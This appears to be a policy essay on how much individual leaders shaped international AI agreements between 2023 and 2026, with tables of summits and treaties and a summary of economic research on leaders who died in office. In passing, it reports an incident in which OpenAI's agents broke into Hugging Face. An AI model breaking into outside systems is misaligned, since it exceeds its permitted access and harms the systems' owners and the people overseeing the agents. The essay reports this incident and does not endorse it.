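Trump's usual reason for resisting limits is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in Ireland. This explains why he wouldn't slow American companies alone, since Chinese ones could catch up, but it explains less well why he refused to negotiate joint limits in September, since limits that slowed both countries equally could preserve the American lead. His defenders could argue that the United States would struggle to check whether China was complying. They could also point to a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American frontier AI, as reported in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

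Trump's chip policy fits the competition explanation poorly. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A president who cared above all about staying ahead would probably guard chips most closely, since training frontier models depends on them. Trump argues that if America doesn't sell chips to China, the Chinese will make their own. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also favoured sales, while Bessent was more hawkish. Competition with China can justify either selling chips or withholding them, so it cannot by itself explain which the government does.

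The government tightened its controls on 16 November. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the restrictions, which came after press investigations embarrassed the administration over its chip sales and three days before Trump met Xi on friendly terms.

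Nvidia's influence would explain the chip sales and perhaps some of Trump's optimism. Huang told him during their call that predictions of an AI takeover were inconsistent with America winning the race. When Huang resigned in November, while Nvidia's board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him, Trump pressed the directors to take him back, and they did. But the technology industry was divided. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed slower development, and Trump dismissed the idea within a day. He listened to the company that sells the chips over companies that build the models, and his own beliefs may have guided that choice.

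David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, may be a more direct source for the September posts. Sacks had blamed AI alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. As the warnings spread in September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the panic was a coordinated operation tied to the election season. Trump made much the same accusation against Democrats. Sacks's influence would also fit the change in Trump's views between early 2024 and 2026, because Sacks became a prominent supporter only in June 2024, when he hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco. But Trump had called climate change and the Russia investigation hoaxes long before Sacks advised him. Sacks may have supplied the claim about AI, although Trump was already inclined to believe such claims.

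If advisers determined the policy, though, it is hard to say which ones. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team was divided over regulation, and that Bessent's preference for modest, voluntary guardrails had shaped policy in recent months. In September Trump signed what Bessent recommended, even though his rhetoric resembled Sacks's.

One explanation is that Trump cares about the message and leaves the details to others. Another is that Bessent designed his guardrails so that Trump would accept them. In that case, the president's belief affected policy even if he approved every proposal he saw, because it discouraged his officials from proposing mandatory rules. This kind of blocking leaves almost no evidence. A draft of the accord with binding terms crossed out would reveal it, but cautious officials might never have written one.

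### What Trump's refusal stopped

The measures that people around Trump wanted in 2026 had mixed fortunes:

| Measure | Who wanted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Bessent and the Chinese government | Agreed in September |
| Internal controls and outside audits at AI companies | Bessent, in voluntary form | Six companies signed the accord |
| Safety framework with China | Members of Congress and AI executives | Trump ruled it out in September, then promised "joint guardrails" |
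| International rules on AI | Macron, Carney and Burnham | The United States opposed them |
| Federal law on frontier AI | Members of Congress from both parties | Not passed |

Measures that restricted nobody went ahead, but Trump's belief may well have blocked the safety framework. It is the most likely case because American executives and lawmakers wanted it, Xi was at least talking about control, and Bessent already had negotiations under way. The delay may have lasted only two months, if the joint guardrails turn out to be real. Whether another Republican president would have refused is uncertain. The party was fairly united against Biden's order, but by 2026 it was divided on AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, was among the most vocal in warning about it, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, became a co-chair of a new AI safety caucus.

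Trump can also block policy at the G20, because its members normally act by consensus. The United States, which was due to host the December summit in Miami, had asked the other members not to govern AI. Burnham had drawn the opposite conclusion from the year's incidents. He planned to seek his compact in 2027, when Britain would be the host, but Trump would still have to agree.

Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Trump might never have to veto an AI bill, though, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. If Republican senators stopped a bill there, his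 opinion of AI would matter only as far as it had influenced theirs.

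## How much AI diplomacy since 2023 depended on particular leaders

Trump can block G20 rules on AI, but much AI diplomacy goes through bodies where no single leader has a veto. Committees, ministers and ambassadors have produced a treaty, two UN resolutions and a scientific panel, most of which are not associated with a famous politician. Anyone who studies only the best-known leaders will therefore overestimate leaders' influence. A fairer estimate starts with what governments agreed and then identifies who was behind each agreement.

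### Counting the agreements

The list below covers the main international agreements, summits and new bodies on AI from May 2023 to early December 2026. It leaves out domestic measures, such as Biden's executive order, and proposals that other governments have not yet accepted, such as Burnham's Manchester Compact.

An item counts as a leader's documented personal initiative if it meets three conditions:

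- The leader made a specific decision that created the item or greatly changed it.
- The decision went beyond routine duties, such as chairing a meeting when the country's turn came or approving a text that officials had negotiated.
- Someone outside the leader's own government supports the account.

An item is doubtful if the leader visibly shaped it but the evidence does not satisfy one condition. The rule tests only whether the leader took the initiative, so a leader who meets it may have acted from conviction, ambition or national interest.

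| Item | Date | Personal initiative by a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May–December 2023 | Doubtful: Kishida promoted it, but Japan was chairing the G7 |
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | Yes: Sunak |
| US–China talks on AI | November 2023–May 2024 | No: unclear who proposed them |
| UN resolution drafted by the United States | March 2024 | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | May 2024 | No |
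| Seoul summit | May 2024 | No |
| UN resolution drafted by China | July 2024 | No |
| International network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | No |
| Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | No: officials had developed the policy |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | Doubtful: Macron set the tone, but France had already agreed to host |
| G7 statement on AI and prosperity | June 2025 | No |
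| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | August 2025 | No |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Doubtful: Bessent credited Trump, his own superior |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Doubtful: Macron convened it, but outside evidence of how it began is thin |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | November 2026 | No: unclear who proposed it |

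Leaders personally started or reshaped between 1 and 5 of the 16 items (6 to 31 per cent). The Bletchley summit is the only clear case. Four others are doubtful, and leaders did neither for the remaining eleven.

The share rises if Sunak also gets credit for what followed his summit. Without Bletchley there might have been no meetings in Seoul, Paris or New Delhi, and no network of institutes. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) called the network one of the most tangible innovations of the summit series. Paris is already among the doubtful cases, so adding Seoul, New Delhi and the network brings the total to 8 of 16. But this assumes that nobody else would have started a similar series or network.

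Bletchley did bring in countries that existing forums left out. CSIS listed nine participants, including China, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Indonesia, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) or the Global Partnership on AI. Those forums also dealt mainly with aspects of AI other than frontier models. Without Bletchley, governments would probably still have held talks on AI in 2023, but not a large meeting on frontier models that included China.

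The count also depends on the records. It misses some initiatives by leaders because the relevant papers are closed, and it includes some false ones because officials flattered leaders by giving them credit. It also counts a short statement the same as a treaty.

### What committees and ambassadors produced

The only legally binding agreement on the list, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, came from a committee. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began studying a possible treaty in 2019 and negotiating one in 2022. Its members' ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. The treaty obliges countries that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets them exempt national security. Work on it started long before ChatGPT appeared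 and before Sunak or Biden had said much about AI, so their beliefs can't explain why it exists, though another American president might not have signed it.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The American resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one called for help for poorer countries to build and use AI. Each country joined the consensus on the other's text. Neither resolution is binding, and each suited its sponsor, since the United States wanted other countries to adopt its language on AI safety and China wanted support from developing countries.

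The scientific panel and the global dialogue are harder to classify. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up the advisory group that recommended both in 2024, and the General Assembly created them the following year. Guterres doesn't head a government, so he isn't a leader under the rule, but he might well have counted under a wider rule that included heads of international organisations.

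Scientists and diplomats then did most of the work. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Before it opened, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This is what one would expect if governments were acting on their interests, because most have no frontier AI companies to restrain and would benefit from help in using AI.

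A process without a dominant leader can still produce alarming warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, also co-chairs the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that when the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, he said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Burnham publicly expressed a similar view five months later, and unlike the panel, he can commit a government to act on it.

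### Kishida and the Hiroshima process

Among the doubtful cases, Fumio Kishida, Japan's prime minister from 2021 to 2024, has the strongest claim to have started an AI initiative before Sunak did. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit on 19 May, G7 leaders told their ministers to discuss generative AI and report within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year*. By 30 October the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Two days later, Kishida joined the Bletchley summit online and promised a fuller framework by the end of the year, according to The Japan Times (2023).

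Several pieces of evidence support a personal role for Kishida. Four days before the Hiroshima summit, he told reporters that he was eager to agree on international rules and launch the process, according to Arab News Japan. In October he announced that he would hold a video conference of G7 leaders to settle the code, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The framework took seven months, a speed that the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo praised in an article by the Government of Japan (2024). Sam Altman of OpenAI later thanked Kishida for his leadership, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Side Event on Generative AI at the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting*. But Altman was speaking at Kishida's own event, and OpenAI had good reason to like a voluntary code.

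But the G7's digital ministers had met in Japan at the end of April and already planned talks on generative AI. ChatGPT was then five months old, and whoever chaired the G7 that year would have had to put AI on the agenda. Chairing international meetings also gave Japan's prime minister, Kishida, more chances to speak about AI. When he launched a group of countries supporting the process in May 2024, he was in Paris because Japan was chairing the OECD's annual meeting, according to KrASIA.

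Kishida himself described the danger mildly. At the Paris event, he said he believed generative AI could enrich the world, and gave disinformation as an example of its "dark side" (Kishida, 2024, *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). The G7 code covers much more, including models that copy themselves or train other models, which suggests that officials or other governments supplied the concern about extreme risks. Nuclear disarmament was a much older and better-documented cause for Kishida. He represented Hiroshima in parliament, and in the same interview before the summit he promised a strong message about a world without nuclear weapons.

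The G7 Hiroshima process also continued after Kishida left office in October 2024. The following February, the OECD launched a system for companies to report how they apply the process's code of conduct, according to the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kishida probably made the process faster and more prominent, but a different Japanese prime minister would probably have started something like it.

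### Comparing one leader with another

Several handovers since 2023 offer a chance to check whether a new leader changed policy, but in each of them something else changed too.

When Keir Starmer replaced Sunak in July 2024, Britain's prime minister, ruling party and ministers all changed at once. Labour had promised binding rules for frontier AI and then put growth first, so party policy can't easily explain the shift. Starmer himself, his advisers and the weak British economy are all possible causes, and the handover can't separate their effects. It gives clearer evidence about AISI, which Starmer kept without sharing Sunak's public emphasis on extreme risk. By then, the institute's survival didn't depend on Sunak's conviction.

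The change from Biden to Trump is even harder to interpret, because another Republican president would probably have cancelled Biden's order too. But Trump's government kept the American institute that tests AI models, on a budget of about $10 million a year. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. Trump also reached an understanding with Xi about human decisions in war, as Biden had. The two presidents spoke very differently about AI but had some similar policies, which suggests that those policies serve lasting American interests.

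Burnham's arrival in July 2026 looks like a cleaner comparison because the party stayed in power, Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister and AISI kept advising Downing Street. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told lawmakers it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, so he almost immediately faced different pressures than Starmer had.

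Researchers often handle such cases with difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a country that got a new leader, then subtract the change in a similar country that kept its leader. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 10, that British prime ministers' warnings about losing control of AI rose from 3 under Starmer to 8 under Burnham, while Macron's rose from 2 to 6 over the same period. Subtracting France's rise of 4 from Britain's rise of 5 would leave only 1 point due to the change of prime minister. This estimate is valid only if Britain would otherwise have moved as France did, which is questionable, partly because Macron's Paris Call may have influenced Burnham.

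Burnham and Trump drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents at the same time, but this can't show that their beliefs were the reason. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so its president has more to lose from international limits, while Britain's large testing institute gives its prime minister more expertise to offer. The two leaders also received somewhat different evidence. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about self-improving AI, while Nvidia's chief executive assured Trump that predictions of an AI takeover were wrong. Trump's Republican critics, such as Steve Bannon, are a better comparison in one respect because they share his country and party, but none of them has had to make the decision as president.

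China's language on AI risk changed under the same leader. Xi gave his first known public warning specifically about losing control of AI in July 2026, after more than 13 years in power. A fixed personal belief can't explain this change, so new information, the progress of Chinese companies or a change in Xi's own opinion must have played a part. The comparison rules out only the simplest form of the conviction explanation, in which a leader takes office with a view and government policy follows from it.

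### Why economists study leaders who die in office

Economists have a better way to separate a leader's influence from everything else that changes at a handover. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines whether national leaders affect economic growth. This is hard to measure because growth also affects who leads, since voters tend to re-elect governments in a boom and remove them in a recession. If growth changes after a government loses an election, the cause may be the conditions that made it lose rather than the new leader.

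Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths, a heart attack for example, has nothing to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations because the killers may have been reacting to events in the country. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and included 57 suitable deaths.

For each death, they compared average annual growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always fluctuates, so they had to work out how big a change chance alone would produce. If a country's growth has a variance of σ² from year to year, the difference between two averages of T years has a variance of 2σ²/T. Their main statistic, J, compares the actual changes with that figure:

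J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T)]

J should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference, and higher if they do. Squaring the changes is essential because a leader's death may lower or raise growth, depending on whether the leader was good or bad. The average change was almost exactly zero, so a simple average would have hidden the effect.

In these countries, the standard deviation of growth was about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would typically produce a change of about 3.8 points between five-year averages. Jones and Olken found that J was 1.31, meaning the changes varied 31 per cent more than expected by chance. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect disappeared when they moved each leader's death back five or six years, as it should if the deaths had caused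 it.

The effect came from autocracies, where J was 1.62, and was strongest where no parties or legislature limited the leader. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but they had only 22 democratic leaders in their sample and could easily have missed a moderate one. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. The evidence for fiscal and trade policy was ambiguous. They found no unusual change in wars, but wars were too rare for a reliable test.

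These results give some reason to expect Xi's beliefs to matter more than Burnham's or Carney's. But diplomacy differs from growth because even a democratic leader can usually call a summit or refuse to sign a declaration without asking parliament.

AI diplomacy offers no comparable set of deaths, because none of the leaders who hosted or sponsored an item on the list died in office. Sunak lost an election, Biden withdrew from one, and Kishida stepped down when he was unpopular. Even if one had died, five years haven't yet passed since 2023, and no yearly figure measures diplomacy the way GDP measures an economy.

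Two departures come fairly close to a test of whether individual leaders matter. Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president who co-hosted the Seoul summit, lost power after he declared martial law in December 2024. His fall had almost nothing to do with AI, but his successor was an opponent from another party, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the person from that of the party. Pope Francis, the head of state of Vatican City, died in April 2025, ten months after addressing the G7 on AI. His successor, Leo XIV, raised the subject within days of his election. That continuity doesn't show that popes' beliefs are unimportant, because Francis had appointed most of the cardinals who chose Leo. Jones and Olken warn that their test will not detect leaders' influence if successive leaders are too alike.

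### Von der Leyen and the same sentence

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction risk in September 2023, six weeks before Sunak did. If quoting it showed a conviction strong enough to drive policy, both leaders should have followed it with new action against extreme risks.

Sunak held a summit and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), while von der Leyen's first priority was to finish the AI Act. She also wanted minimum global standards for AI, and she announced that AI start-ups could train their models on the EU's supercomputers, three of which she said were among the five most powerful in the world. Three days before that announcement, she had told the G20 that even AI's inventors were asking politicians to regulate it (von der Leyen (2023), in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*).

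The EU went further than Britain in one respect, because the AI Act imposed binding duties on developers of the most powerful models. But the Commission's original proposal had hardly dealt with such models, and the Parliament and national governments negotiated most of those rules. Von der Leyen isn't fully comparable with Sunak, because she can only propose laws, not pass them. Still, both leaders mostly used the tools they already had: a bill in progress and a network of supercomputers for her, and a taskforce and the ability to convene a summit for him.

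Her emphasis kept changing after that. In 2025 she called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". On 16 September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier AI to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, described this as a major shift. In the same speech, she said it was time to slow down self-improving models.

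According to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026), she attributed her concern to the Hugging Face incident and to the chief executives who had told the EU to "pace the frontier", and argued that if the people building the technology were clear about the danger, politicians should be too. Dario Amodei had called for slower development four days earlier. Her reasons therefore fit explanations based on events and advisers better than one based on a conviction she had held since 2023.

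Von der Leyen's proposals were modest. She invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down, and promised to work with Canada and Britain on testing, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Carney attended the speech as her guest.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about AI since leaving Google, and from Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment in its own technology, and the leaders agreed to return to AI in February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Von der Leyen also called for faster use of AI. Macron, who had secured the Paris Call four days earlier,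 said Europe had no time to lose and had to invest more, as AFP's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported in French. Both leaders may sincerely want safer AI as well as more European AI, but the meeting did more to advance European AI than to make AI safer.

### Which decisions leaders controlled

A leader may settle some decisions about a summit, such as the guest list, almost alone while barely affecting the rest. Britain limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger guest list helped France attract investors but made agreement much harder, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Bletchley's declaration had 29 signatories and the Paris statement had 61.

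Leaders have less control over what other governments promise. Gill thought that, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, its results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. Sunak may therefore have achieved more than most hosts would have, but the summit produced no binding rules.

By 22 September, Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, and he presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain would have chaired the G20 that year under any prime minister, but another might have chosen a different priority.

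The ratings below are judgements about how likely it is that another person in the same office would have decided differently. They cover the leader's personal influence on the decision, whatever the motive.

| Decision | Leader's part | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to meet | Large for new meetings, small for regular ones | No other country was competing to hold the first AI summit. The G7, the G20 and UN bodies meet anyway. |
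| When to meet | Moderate | Sunak pushed for a summit within about five months, and Macron called the November 2026 meeting outside the usual calendar. Incidents and fixed calendars often decide the date. |
| Who hosts | Large at Bletchley, small to moderate later | Sunak sought the role. South Korea, France and India took on an existing series, and G7 and G20 members take turns. |
| Agenda | Moderate | Hosts moved the emphasis from safety to action to impact, and Burnham chose AI for the G20. But the emphasis usually suited the host country's economy, and officials helped to set it. |
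| Commitments | Small for adding them, potentially large for blocking them | Other governments and companies must agree to any promise. One refusal can stop a G20 text, as Trump's might, but it couldn't stop the Paris statement. |
| Survival after a handover | Small | AISI, the American institute and the Hiroshima process all outlasted the leaders who began them. Successors still changed their names, budgets or purposes. |
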